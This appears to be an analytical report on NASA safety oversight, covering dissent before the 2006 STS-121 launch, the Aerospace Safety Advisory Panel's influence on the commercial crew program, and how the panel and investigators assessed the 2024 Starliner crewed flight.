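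The Flight Readiness Review lasted two days and ended on June 17. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that hundreds of people attended and about 20 senior officials voted at the end; the Sun Journal put the number of voters at about 25. Only the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted "no-go". Others at NASA also had doubts. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a combined group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centers who considered the risk unacceptable and thought a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

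Griffin decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness but declined to concur. Spaceflight Now reported that Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

In a joint statement that NASA (2006) issued two days after the review, the two men wrote that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight, but that they did not consider the foam a threat to the crew's safe return. If the foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter on the space station until another shuttle picked them up. O'Connor said he put the risk of losing the vehicle in the unacceptable range but "did not consider us to be there for the loss of the crew", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

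Griffin also relied on the station as a refuge. According to *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that a foam strike would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and that NASA could then consider a repair, a rescue flight or a long stay on the station. But he disagreed with his two officials about the ramps and did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating. NASA needed the shuttle to finish building the station, and he openly defended taking the shuttle's 2010 retirement date into account when deciding to fly.

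Neither official took his objection further. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that both said in handwritten notes on the certificate that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew would have somewhere to wait for rescue. An appeal within NASA would have been pointless, since the Administrator had already decided.

All three men may have relied too heavily on the refuge. It would have helped only if the astronauts reached the station and NASA could then launch a second shuttle, presumably with the same type of ramps on its tank. That launch would have exposed another crew to the same risk, probably while the public watched the first crew wait. Still, this was a much better plan than Columbia's crew had, and those who disagreed with Griffin about the ramps thought it good enough.

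Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. Its safe return is weak evidence of who was right, because even the more pessimistic calculation gave a single flight about a 98 percent chance of avoiding the problem.

In this case Griffin overrode a formal objection about the risk to the vehicle. NASA's chief engineer and safety chief both signed the certificate without agreeing, so the review did not require their approval. Because of their dissent, Griffin had to defend his decision in public, and Wayne Hale, the shuttle program manager, called the open expression of reservations "a great step forward" from earlier reviews. But NASA still flew the ramps that the two officials wanted to redesign first.

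If O'Connor had held one of the three keys that the 2002 task force proposed, he could have kept Discovery on the ground, but he might not have done so. He thought the risk to the crew acceptable, and he knew when he voted that Griffin could launch despite his objection. An official can more easily vote "no" on principle when the vote will not delay the agency by months. With a key, O'Connor might have insisted on new ramps, or he might have decided that a threat to the vehicle alone did not justify stopping the flight.

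### How an authority can weaken

Scolese and O'Connor were senior enough for their objections to make the news. A technical authority can also lose its influence gradually, without anybody overruling it. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), Dulac, system safety professor Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how this might happen to NASA's Independent Technical Authority. NASA had asked them to find ways to measure whether the authority was working, and the agency's technical authority program paid for part of the research.

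They built a computer model whose nine parts, including the launch rate, safety staffing and the authority itself, affect one another through feedback. For example, a run of successful launches makes managers complacent, and they move money away from safety work. Accidents are rare, so years pass without one, and the managers conclude that the cuts did no harm.

The researchers ran the model 200 times, varying the authority's starting conditions by up to 30 percent either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and then slowly declined, mainly because its success made safety look like a solved problem. Even so, risk stayed low for a long time.

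In the remaining runs, the authority lacked the resources, staff or support it needed. It gained influence briefly and then collapsed. Serious accidents followed, and the simulated agency put more money into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use the money well. Although its overwhelmed staff could still refuse waivers, they began issuing large numbers of them so that the shuttle could keep flying.

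The three-quarters figure depends on which conditions the researchers chose to vary and by how much, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. In their example of a successful authority, the first serious incident or accident came around month 850, or about 71 years in, whereas the real shuttle flew for only thirty years. The model is more useful for showing how decline might happen and what NASA could watch for.

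Waivers were a poor early warning because they accumulated only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation was an earlier sign. If too many arrived at once, the staff cut corners, their fixes worked less well, and more problems followed. The most promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. NASA had reason to worry about recruitment, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had found in 2003 that safety careers had lost standing within the agency.

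Dulac and colleagues also found that the authority was not fully independent. NASA had protected the warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure, but not the trusted agents who supplied much of their information. An agent working to a project's deadline might have little time to look for problems in that project. NASA's later arrangement raises a similar concern, because the organizations that supply the technical authorities also support the programs.

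In an earlier version of the model, giving contractors more work made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate their work. Beyond that point, risk rose sharply.

### The panel's concerns since 2025

That result matters more now that NASA relies on companies for much of its crewed spaceflight. In its report for 2024, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that NASA had to keep "the necessary controls over safety-related development decisions" as it bought more from industry. A year later, the panel named technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA's February 2026 announcement.

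The panel set out four principles, summarized in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. NASA should keep technical authority independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply its standards consistently across programs, and give the authority adequate resources and the lasting commitment of agency leaders. The panel worried that changes of leadership, departing staff and uncertain budgets would make it harder for NASA to oversee its commercial partners. The Columbia board's proposal centered on independence, but the panel's worries about staff and money are closer to the reasons the authority failed in the MIT model.

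Administrator Jared Isaacman welcomed the report and said NASA had to improve "how we structure oversight". He pointed to NASA's effort to convert contractor jobs to civil service ones, which could help rebuild the engineering staff that the technical authorities draw on. He did not promise any specific change to technical authority.

Three months later he reorganized the agency. NASA (2026) announced on May 22 that the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer, and that the mission directorates would report directly to the Administrator. NASA said Kshatriya's dual role would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) noted that new Administrators often rearrange the agency, so the change may not have been a response to the panel. In October, NASA (2026) named Christina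 Koch, an engineer and astronaut who flew on Artemis II, as acting deputy chief engineer from November 1. The MIT researchers would probably see it as a good sign that someone of her standing took the job, though a single appointment doesn't establish a trend.

The reorganization may help an engineer who wants to stop a launch. The chief engineer now holds NASA's highest civil service post, and because the mission directorates no longer report to him, he is not directly responsible for their schedules. But the reorganization also removes a step from the appeals process. An engineer overruled by the chief engineer can no longer appeal to a separate associate administrator, so the next appeal goes to the Administrator, to whom the mission directorates also report.

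In the handbook, the safety chief's authority comes from the Administrator through the associate administrator. If NASA still follows that rule, the safety chief now receives authority through the chief engineer, and the two positions whose holders voted "no-go" in 2006 are no longer equal.

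## What did the panel say about commercial crew before 2024, and how did NASA respond?

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA relied on American companies to develop new spacecraft to take astronauts to the International Space Station. The panel found specific faults with this Commercial Crew Program, and NASA acted on most of them at least in part. But NASA was often already working on the problem, so it is hard to tell how much the advice mattered. The panel's clearest success was in a dispute about its own access to information.

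### Buying a spacecraft that did not exist yet

In his *Statement of Vice Admiral Joseph W. Dyer, USN (Retired)*, the panel's chair told a House subcommittee in 2015 that NASA obtains space systems in three ways. He said it makes some satellites itself, manages companies that build launch vehicles to its specifications, and buys services, such as commercial satellite launches, that the market has already shown to be safe and reliable.

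Under commercial crew, the companies own the spacecraft and control the design, while NASA buys transport. NASA certifies each system before its astronauts fly on it, and can refuse to do so. Dyer objected that NASA was trying to buy a service when the product was still immature enough to need managing. NASA would have to judge designs that it had not directed and knew less about than its own.

The panel had explained the danger in more detail two years earlier. NASA was then supporting Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada through Space Act Agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary government contracts but could not include most of NASA's safety requirements. NASA had planned to use an ordinary contract for this phase but switched to the agreements because Congress had appropriated only $406 million of the $850 million requested for fiscal year 2012.

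The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2012* (2013) described how a company short of money could save some by accepting more risk to the crew. NASA would have limited visibility into that choice and no power to prevent it. By the time the company applied for certification, a safer design might be unaffordable, and NASA would have to keep relying on foreign spacecraft or waive its requirements. The companies had also done considerable design work before NASA finished updating its main requirements documents in August 2012.

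The panel was especially worried about an option in the agreements that let a company fly its own crew in orbit before NASA had certified the spacecraft. The Federal Aviation Administration would license the flight but had no authority over crew safety systems, so possibly nobody in government would have certified that the crew was safe. The program manager said NASA had no plan to use the option, and the panel wondered why NASA kept it.

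SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Worries About Commercial Crew Planning-Funding Disconnect* noted that the panel had objected to Space Act Agreements before. NASA had since added a certification contract alongside them, so that each company could discuss early which requirements it wanted to change. The panel said NASA did this because of concerns from "the ASAP and others". That is fairly direct evidence of influence, although it comes from the panel itself.

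NASA also agreed to use an ordinary contract for the final phase, which covered testing and certification. The panel "strongly" favored a cost-type contract, in which the government pays the company's allowable costs. It thought a fixed price suited only low-risk work with clear requirements, because it would make it harder for a company to put more resources into unexpected problems. NASA chose a fixed price anyway. In panel minutes that SpaceRef published, Dyer called the program underfunded and referred to the "force-fitting" of the available money into the contract.

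Later events partly support the panel. In February 2026, NASA released an investigation of Boeing's Starliner crew capsule, which had a troubled flight with astronauts in 2024. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators named three root causes. One was NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the program, which they found had kept the agency from learning enough about the spacecraft to accept it as a service. The panel had made a similar point in 2013. But SpaceX worked under the same contract model and has carried NASA's crews since 2020, so the model alone cannot explain Boeing's trouble.

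The investigators identified another root cause in the program's culture, which sought two successful providers and accepted more risk as a result. This finding is awkward for the panel, which had supported keeping two companies through certification, and Dyer had urged Congress to pay for the competition. The panel did specify two "adequately funded" contractors, and it wanted competition partly for safety. Still, NASA followed this advice, and doing so seems to have made it harder for managers to be strict with the weaker company.

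### The panel's complaint about secrecy

For years, the panel had been asking how NASA would certify the new spacecraft. NASA's director of commercial spaceflight development, Phil McAlister, kept giving reasons why he could not share the information. In his testimony, Dyer listed five, in the order the panel had heard them:

1. NASA was still deciding how to buy the service.
2. The information was "pre-decisional".
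3. An investigation was still under way.
4. The information was sensitive because NASA was choosing between bidders.
5. A losing bidder had filed a protest.

Dyer accepted that each of these statements was true, but did not think any of them should have been an absolute barrier. He pointed out that the panel's members were special government employees, so NASA could presumably have shown them confidential material.

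In its report for 2014, the panel told NASA and Congress that it could offer no informed opinion on whether the commercial crew program was safe enough or its certification process adequate. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Criticizes Commercial Crew Program for Lack of Openness* noted that this criticism appeared prominently at the start of the report. The communication of risk was the only one of nine areas that the panel rated red, its worst rating. The panel also compared the program's secrecy to problems that investigators found after the Challenger and Columbia shuttle losses.

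William Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, replied that the agency had restricted everyone's access to information for almost a year, first to protect the contract competition and then because of the protest. He told SpaceNews that NASA had started briefing the panel after the protest failed. Administrator Charles Bolden did not address the complaint in his first public statement, but before Dyer testified, Bolden promised to remove the barriers.

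Members of Congress took the panel's side. In February, at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing *The Commercial Crew Program* (2015), subcommittee chairman Steven Palazzo called it "unacceptable" to deny information to the panel or to Congress. His committee had also struggled for a year and a half to get answers. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Donna Edwards, shared his concern.

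By the time of its *Annual Report for 2016* (2017), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had the access it had sought. The report described the program's managers as "extremely cooperative" and covered certification in detail. NASA had ruled on about 95 percent of the companies' requests to use alternative technical standards, and on between 65 and 75 percent of their requested variances and the hazard reports due in that phase. The panel called the certification process excellent, after being unable to say two years earlier whether it was adequate.

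The protest cannot explain secrecy that had lasted for years, although NASA might have become more open anyway once the protest ended. SpaceNews noted that, according to the panel, NASA handed over some of the information in mid-December 2014, only after the panel warned that it would write about the refusal in its report. The panel could not compel NASA to produce documents, but its threat to publicize the refusal worked.

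However, it worked only after NASA had chosen Boeing and SpaceX for the final phase in September 2014. At the time of that choice, the panel did not know enough to judge how NASA would certify what the companies built.

### Fueling the rocket with astronauts aboard

Launch crews traditionally fuel a rocket hours before liftoff, and the astronauts board afterwards. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX wanted to reverse the order for its Falcon 9, a procedure known as "load and go". The company chills its liquid oxygen far below the usual temperature to make it denser, so more fits in the tank and the rocket can lift more. The oxygen warms in the tank, so SpaceX loads it shortly before launch, when the astronauts would already be strapped into the capsule on top.

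On September 1, 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad before a test firing and destroyed its satellite. The rocket had no crew, but the accident made it much more urgent to decide whether astronauts should board before or after fueling. According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who led another group of NASA advisers, said the group was unanimous that "nobody is ever near the pad when they fuel a booster". SpaceX replied that it would re-evaluate its fueling process once it had the results of the accident investigation, and add controls if necessary.

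The safety panel was less absolute and did not ask NASA to forbid the fueling process. In its January 2017 report, it worried that nobody adequately understood how the very cold propellants affected the rocket as its temperature changed during loading. The panel wanted the investigators to look for other hazards of this kind as well as the cause of the explosion. It also asked NASA's top managers to accept the extra risk only if the benefits justified it. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA safety advisory group raises concerns about SpaceX rocket fueling process* (2017) accurately described this as urging NASA to scrutinize the process.

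A year later, as SpaceNews reported in January 2018, the panel took a firmer position and recommended that NASA not certify SpaceX's system until it better understood how the helium tanks inside the rocket's oxygen tank behaved. Investigators had traced the explosion to these tanks, where liquid oxygen had become trapped between the liner and the composite wrapping around it.

By May 2018, panel members believed that NASA could use load and go for crewed flights. Brent Jett, a panel member and former astronaut, expected the program to decide soon, according to SpaceNews. NASA later allowed it. SpaceX redesigned the helium tanks and first launched astronauts in May 2020, fueling the rocket with them aboard.

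NASA therefore did broadly what the panel wanted. The panel may have made senior managers examine the decision more carefully, but it probably did not prompt the technical work. NASA had joined the accident investigation and begun its own independent review before the panel published its 2017 report. SpaceX already had good reason to study the tanks, having just lost a rocket and a customer's satellite.

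### The 1-in-270 requirement and the parachutes

NASA wanted the chance of losing the crew on a commercial mission to be no more than 1 in 270, or about 0.37 percent. Engineers estimate this risk by combining the probabilities of the many failures that could kill a crew. The limit covered the time a capsule spent docked at the space station as well as the launch and landing. NASA had proposed limits for Orion, its own deep-space capsule, that came to about 1 in 245 for the launch and return alone.

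In its report for 2016, the panel warned that the companies might not meet the requirement without further protection. The risk of a strike by a micrometeoroid or piece of orbital debris contributed most to the estimate. A stronger design might not be enough, so NASA might also have to change how it operated the spacecraft, for example by inspecting a capsule for damage before it left the station.

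The panel also warned against defining acceptable risk as "the best we can do given the constraints". If a capsule fell short of 1 in 270, the panel wanted someone senior enough at NASA to acknowledge the remaining risk openly and decide whether to accept it. NASA was already reviewing the shortfall, and the panel listed it among the program's top risks. Debris was still one of the two main dangers to crews in a later annual report, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Urges Vigilance as U.S. Resumes Human Space Launches*.

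Nobody can tell from the flight record whether NASA meets the requirement. If the true risk is 1 in 270 per mission, the chance of flying twelve missions without losing a crew is about 96 percent, and if the risk is twice as high, the chance is still about 91 percent. The number is useful because it makes engineers find the largest risks and work on those first, but the panel stressed that any such estimate has a "fairly large uncertainty band".

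Parachutes were the other main danger. In 2017 the panel listed them among the systems for which the companies still had to back up their analysis with tests, and in the later report it found them challenging for both companies. NASA and the companies responded with more testing. When NASA announced the report for 2019, Patricia Sanders, by then the panel's chair, welcomed the "significant amount of testing" under way across NASA's human spaceflight programs.

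In its report for 2012, the panel wrote that one successful demonstration, or even a few, would mean almost nothing statistically unless engineers understood all the data. Starliner's parachutes later illustrated this. They performed normally in the spacecraft's first uncrewed flight test in December 2019, and NASASpaceflight (2020) reported that the landing loads were far below NASA's limit. But at the end of 2023, Boeing was still strengthening the parachute lines and redesigning their joints.

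### Starliner's second software flaw

The December 2019 test had other problems. An error in Starliner's mission timer cut the flight short, and the capsule returned without reaching the station. On February 6, 2020, panel member Paul Hill disclosed at a public meeting that engineers had found a second serious software flaw during the flight. Neither NASA nor Boeing had reported it publicly, according to The Space Review.

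The flaw affected the maneuver in which the capsule discards its service module, which holds many of the thrusters, before reentry. The software did not match the commands to the right valves. Hill said that, uncorrected, the flaw would have made the thrusters fire incorrectly and the module move out of control as it separated, which could have caused a "catastrophic spacecraft failure". Engineers found the mistake in ground testing while Starliner was in orbit and fixed it before the capsule returned.

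SpaceNews reported that the panel recommended a review of how Boeing verified its software. Roulette (2020) reported in *Boeing's botched Starliner test flirted with 'catastrophic' failure* that the panel wanted NASA to examine the process before letting Starliner carry people.

Boeing accepted the panel's suggestions and the recommendations of an investigation team it led jointly with NASA, and said it was already re-verifying the flight software. It was less willing to accept Hill's description of the danger, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel* quoted Boeing's view that the result of the faulty thruster firing was "unclear". NASA planned to assess safety within Boeing's organization. Starliner made a second uncrewed flight in 2022 before it carried any astronauts.

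The panel had learned of the flaw from NASA, and the joint team was already studying it, so the investigation did not depend on the panel. Without Hill's disclosure, NASA and Boeing would have chosen when and how to tell the public about a failure that could have destroyed the capsule, though they might have done so soon anyway. Because the panel spoke first, Boeing had to discuss its verification process in public while the investigation was still going on.

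The work on software did not resolve Starliner's other problems. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights, and Administrator Jared Isaacman said in 2026 that the investigations into those flights had not dealt with the root causes. Engineers had often fixed a fault without finding its cause, or had accepted it as an unexplained anomaly.

### A postponement within days

In May 2023, NASA and Boeing were preparing to fly astronauts on Starliner that summer. At a public meeting late that month, the panel urged NASA to have an independent team look at the work remaining before the flight. Within days, NASA and Boeing postponed the launch.

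The timing is weak evidence that the panel caused the delay. NASA and Boeing gave technical reasons for it. Joints in the parachute lines were weaker than engineers had believed, and tape that Boeing had used throughout the capsule could burn. Either problem would have been a good reason to wait, whatever the panel said. An independent team could not have reviewed the spacecraft in a few days, so the postponement cannot have resulted from the review the panel wanted. The panel may have made a delay easier to announce, or its members may have seen the same signs of trouble as the managers.

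The panel tracked the repairs in its report for 2023. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's advisory panel makes safety recommendations to agency and congress* listed the remaining work as reducing the risk from the tape, drop-testing the upgraded parachutes and agreeing on a long-term plan to redesign the batteries. Boeing said it would not fly a crew until it had reduced every identified risk to an acceptable level, and the flight moved to April 2024 at the earliest.

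The table compares NASA's responses to the main warnings.

| The panel's advice | NASA's response | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put certification under enforceable contracts, with a cost-type contract for the final phase | Added an early certification contract but chose a fixed price for the final phase | SpaceX succeeded; investigators later blamed a "hands-off approach" for some of Starliner's trouble | Good for the early contract, according to the panel |
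| Give the panel the information it needs | Blamed procurement rules and a protest, then promised access | Much greater openness by 2016 | Strong; some information arrived after the panel threatened to report the refusal |
| Understand the hazards before fueling with a crew aboard | Joined the accident investigation and ran its own review | NASA allowed the procedure | Weak; the technical work had already begun |
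| Do not certify SpaceX until NASA better understands the helium tanks | Certified the system later | SpaceX redesigned the tanks | Weak; SpaceX had its own reasons to act |
| Acknowledge any shortfall against 1 in 270 and decide at the right level | Kept the issue under review | Debris remained a main danger | Unclear |
| Keep working on the parachutes | More tests | Boeing was still redesigning parts in 2023 | Unclear; NASA also considered this a risk |
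| Review Boeing's software verification | Joint investigation and a planned assessment of Boeing | Boeing re-verified the code, and a second uncrewed flight followed | Strong for publicity, weak for the investigation |
| Get an independent look at Starliner before its crewed flight | Postponed the flight within days | Work on the parachutes and tape | Timing only |

### Was the panel too cautious?

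Critics such as Rand Simberg, an aerospace engineer who writes about space policy, argue that the panel gives too little weight to the drawbacks of delay. Until a commercial capsule was ready, NASA's astronauts depended on Russia's Soyuz to reach the station. A serious problem with Soyuz could have left the station without a crew, so waiting also carried risks. The panel had made a similar argument about grounding the shuttle in 2002.

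The critics' strongest argument is about fueling. Under the traditional procedure, astronauts and the ground crew who help them aboard have to approach a rocket already full of propellant. Under load and go, the rocket is fueled after the astronauts board, so the ground crew can leave first, and the astronauts wait in a capsule with an escape system that can pull them away from an explosion. The traditional procedure is not at all obviously safer. In its 2017 report, the panel discussed the hazards of load and go at some length but did not compare them with the hazards of boarding a fueled rocket.

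The procedure has worked since then. By February 2026, SpaceX had launched twelve regular crew missions for NASA. Those flights alone are weak evidence that it is safe, because even with a 1-in-100 chance of a fueling accident on each flight, all twelve would have gone well about 89 percent of the time. But SpaceX also fueled Falcon 9s for hundreds of satellite launches in the years after the 2016 explosion without another explosion during fueling. At the same 1-in-100 risk, the chance of 300 launches without a fueling accident would have been only about 5 percent.

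The panel had much less evidence when it gave its warning. Falcon 9 had then flown fewer than thirty times, one had exploded on the pad a few months earlier, and the panel finished its report before the accident investigation was complete. The panel said NASA should find out whether SpaceX had identified the hazards and put controls in place, and only then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Stafford's advisers, by contrast, had objected to having people near the pad at all. By May 2018 the panel's members were ready to accept the procedure, two years before any astronaut depended on it. Because the argument ended so early, it probably did not delay SpaceX's first crewed flight.

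The panel sometimes argued against waiting. In minutes that SpaceRef published, its members said it might be time to accept more risk if NASA was open about it and gained something in return. Dyer told Congress that after a failure NASA should fix the problem and carry on instead of "coming to a prolonged standstill". The panel also spent years asking Congress to fund commercial crew properly, and that funding would have shortened the delay that the panel's critics complain about.

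The critics are still right that the panel habitually neglects the drawbacks of delay. It called schedule and budget "secondary factors" in the decision on fueling and did not weigh the drawbacks of a delay against the safety benefits. This is understandable because Congress asked it to advise on safety, but someone else then has to weigh the two. The Administrator can do that as long as the panel only gives advice. If the panel had held a veto in January 2017, its doubts might have forced SpaceX to change a procedure that the panel itself found acceptable sixteen months later.

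## What did the 2024 Starliner crew flight show about the panel?

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time and lost five thrusters as it approached the International Space Station. NASA later brought the capsule home empty and the crew home on a SpaceX Dragon. The panel had observed NASA's deliberations, and in January 2025 it praised them as an example of a strong safety culture. People involved described a much worse process to investigators. The panel had noticed confusion over who was responsible for risk, but it missed, or at least did not report, how hard some people had found it to disagree.

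### The flight

NASA had reason to distrust the thrusters on Starliner's service module before the crewed flight. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified to, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight anyway. According to The Space Review, investigators later wrote that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and in effect mischaracterized how severe the risk was.

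The schedule probably discouraged any long redesign. Over the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Managers who keep expecting to launch within six months have little reason to begin a redesign that would take longer.

Before the launch, the panel had worried instead that decisions about risk might shift to contractors, whose interests could differ from NASA's. When it asked NASA's leaders about this, they assured the panel that everyone understood who was responsible.

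Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on June 5 for a mission of eight to fourteen days. Helium leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds, and five of the module's thrusters stopped working during the approach to the station. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explained that the thrusters had not physically broken. The flight control system stopped using them because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside limits set in the software.

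Starliner could no longer move forward toward the station, and it had less control over where its nose pointed. Wilmore flew it by hand within 250 meters of the station while a planned series of test firings restored four of the five thrusters, and the capsule then docked. The investigators approved of the decision to continue because backing away or heading straight for Earth could have made the thruster problems worse.

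Engineers later traced the failures to two effects of heat. Some of the oxidizer vaporized on its way to the combustion chamber. Seals on the poppet, a moving part of the valve, also swelled out of place and restricted the flow, partly because a defect in design and manufacture had left them poorly held. NASA did not have this full explanation in the summer of 2024, when it had to decide how to bring the crew home.

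NASA and Boeing fired the thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico. After about two months, they still could not quantify the risk of further failures between undocking and the start of the descent.

The astronauts could also get home in a SpaceX Dragon. The station could house two extra people for a few more months, and its managers had stored SpaceX spacesuits on board for emergencies. By the time Starliner docked, it had also met the test objectives that required a crew, so the test did not depend on bringing the astronauts back in it. NASA decided to use a Dragon. Starliner landed empty in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025.

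During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew module failed as well, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. The investigators concluded that losing that last thruster would have killed a crew. The panel wrote that the failure confirmed "the wisdom of the decision" to bring the capsule home empty.

That is only partly right. NASA had decided against a crewed return because of the service module's thrusters, but the thruster that failed was on the crew module, and it failed because of corrosion from leftover fuel that had reacted with air. The last thruster also kept working, so astronauts on board would probably have survived. The failure showed that Starliner had a smaller safety margin than NASA had counted on, but it is poor evidence of how well NASA had reasoned.

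The flight exposed an earlier NASA decision to waive a safety requirement for the crew module's thrusters. Spacecraft normally have to survive a set number of failures in a critical system. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote in its report for 2024 that NASA had apparently lacked the flight or qualification data to justify the waiver. The panel could not tell how NASA had come to grant it.

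### Three accounts of the decision

The panel titled its account of the flight "A Case of Safety Culture" in the report it sent to NASA and Congress on January 25, 2025. It wrote that NASA had demanded proof that a crewed return was safe, instead of assuming it was safe and making dissenters prove otherwise. This was high praise, since managers had done the opposite during Columbia's last flight.

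The same report warned about unclear authority. The panel had seen confusion between a mission management team meeting that Boeing directed and a NASA control board that then asked for more analysis. It thought NASA and Boeing had worked out who had authority over key decisions only as the crisis unfolded, and it predicted that investigators would find more to fix. The warning was easy to miss in press coverage such as Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, which opened with the panel's praise for NASA, the newly disclosed thruster failure and doubts about whether NASA still needed Starliner.

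By December 2025, the panel considered the confusion a more serious fault. At a public meeting, its members said that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight, and that not doing so had muddled later decisions. Panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, said a prompt declaration would have greatly improved communication about who had the authority to decide on the crew's return and how NASA would make that decision.

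In February 2026 NASA released the third account, a 312-page report by its Program Investigation Team. The report's section on the organization drew on 66 interviews. Interviewees agreed that the crew's safety had been the main subject of discussion throughout, but many disliked how the discussions went. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data. The mission management team published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return.

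Some interviewees thought that forceful people in the Commercial Crew Program and at Boeing presented the data too optimistically, as if they were lobbying. The investigators found that this discouraged dissent. One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill", and several brought up unprofessional behavior without being asked. Roulette reported that an official told the investigators the teams had no clear way to resolve conflicts. Staff outside Boeing and the program felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American.

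The table sets the panel's first account beside the investigation and Administrator Jared Isaacman's summary of it.

| Question | The panel in January 2025 | The investigators and Isaacman in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove their case? | Those who thought a crewed return was safe | Some people felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe |
| Could people disagree? | Technical authority experts had an appropriate voice | Overly optimistic presentations discouraged dissent |
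| Who took part? | A broad range of people, all closely involved | Staff outside Boeing and the program felt excluded |
| Were senior leaders engaged? | Yes, including the Administrator | Not enough, according to witnesses Isaacman cited |
| Who was responsible for risk? | Unclear in places | Teams lacked a clear way to settle disputes |

The two accounts in the first row could both be true at different levels of NASA, though they appear to contradict each other. Engineers may have felt in working meetings that they had to prove Starliner was dangerous, while the senior officials who made the final decision wanted proof that it was safe. The decision fits the panel's description, since NASA kept the crew off the capsule when it could not quantify the risk.

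The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. A technical authority may have an official voice while the engineers whose analyses it relies on struggle to be heard. But someone judging an organization's safety culture needs to know about those engineers, and the panel's first account left them out.

### Why the panel described a healthier process

The panel had unusually good access. Its members followed the decision closely, sat in on Flight Readiness Review meetings and asked NASA hard questions in separate sessions. The panel recommended the same arrangement for similar situations.

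Even so, a readiness review is a poor place to find out how people argue. Officials usually arrive with positions their teams have already worked out, and anyone who gave up arguing a week earlier will have little to say. Roulette quoted the investigators on "contentious meetings during technical disagreements early in the mission", well before NASA had settled on a position. The panel knew that the mission management meetings had caused confusion, but it did not say whether its members had attended the ones where people yelled. People might also have behaved better in front of outside observers.

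The choice of sources probably mattered more. The investigators interviewed everyone from senior managers to line engineers about this one mission. The panel's members work part-time and cover all of NASA, and although they talk to employees and contractors, they credited their awareness of safety issues to "candid conversations with many key leaders". A leader who can explain what was decided and why may not know that an engineer three levels down has stopped raising objections.

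The panel had been watching for dismissive responses to safety concerns, especially during stressful operations. Starliner's long stay at the station was the most stressful operation of the year, and people who took part in it later described very similar responses.

The panel's praise was also poorly timed. NASA chartered the investigation team in February 2025, after the panel had published its report, and the team finished in November. Wilmore and Williams were still on the station when the panel praised the process for getting them home safely. NASA's decision already looked right, which made it easy to assume that the process behind it had been good. The panel could have said only that the decision was sound and that it would wait for the investigation before judging the culture.

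There are reasons to be careful with the investigation too. People remember a bitter argument differently after they know how it ended, and the published quotations come from unnamed interviewees. The findings also suited Isaacman, because they concerned decisions made under his predecessor, Bill Nelson. Isaacman said that failures of leadership had reached "right up to the administrator of NASA". But NASA started the investigation ten months before Isaacman took office and finished it under an acting Administrator, so he can't have shaped the interviews.

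The 66 interviews show whether people felt free to disagree much better than the panel's observations do. The case for preferring the interviews is weaker on whether senior leaders were engaged. Isaacman cited witness statements that they were not engaged enough, but the panel had watched the process up close and thought they were. The leaders may have followed the decision closely but done little about problems in the meetings below them.

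### The late mishap declaration

The panel's criticism in December was more specific than its earlier warning about unclear roles, and NASA could act on it. Once NASA declares a mishap, it has to appoint investigators from outside the teams involved. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, the panel's chair, Susan Helms, called this independence a best practice in safety investigation. Her colleague Mark Sirangelo added that declaring a mishap early lets investigators start sooner and makes them more effective.

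NASA had been quicker after Starliner's first uncrewed flight, when it announced that it would designate the mission's timer and software errors a high-visibility close call even though they had endangered nobody. It made no such declaration while Starliner was docked in 2024, although two astronauts had been aboard when the capsule lost control.

NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. One possible explanation is reluctance, since declaring a mishap would have embarrassed a program that badly wanted Starliner to succeed. Another is that the reporting requirements were ambiguous, which is the explanation given in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general. The inspector general also found that delays resulting from the late classification were continuing.

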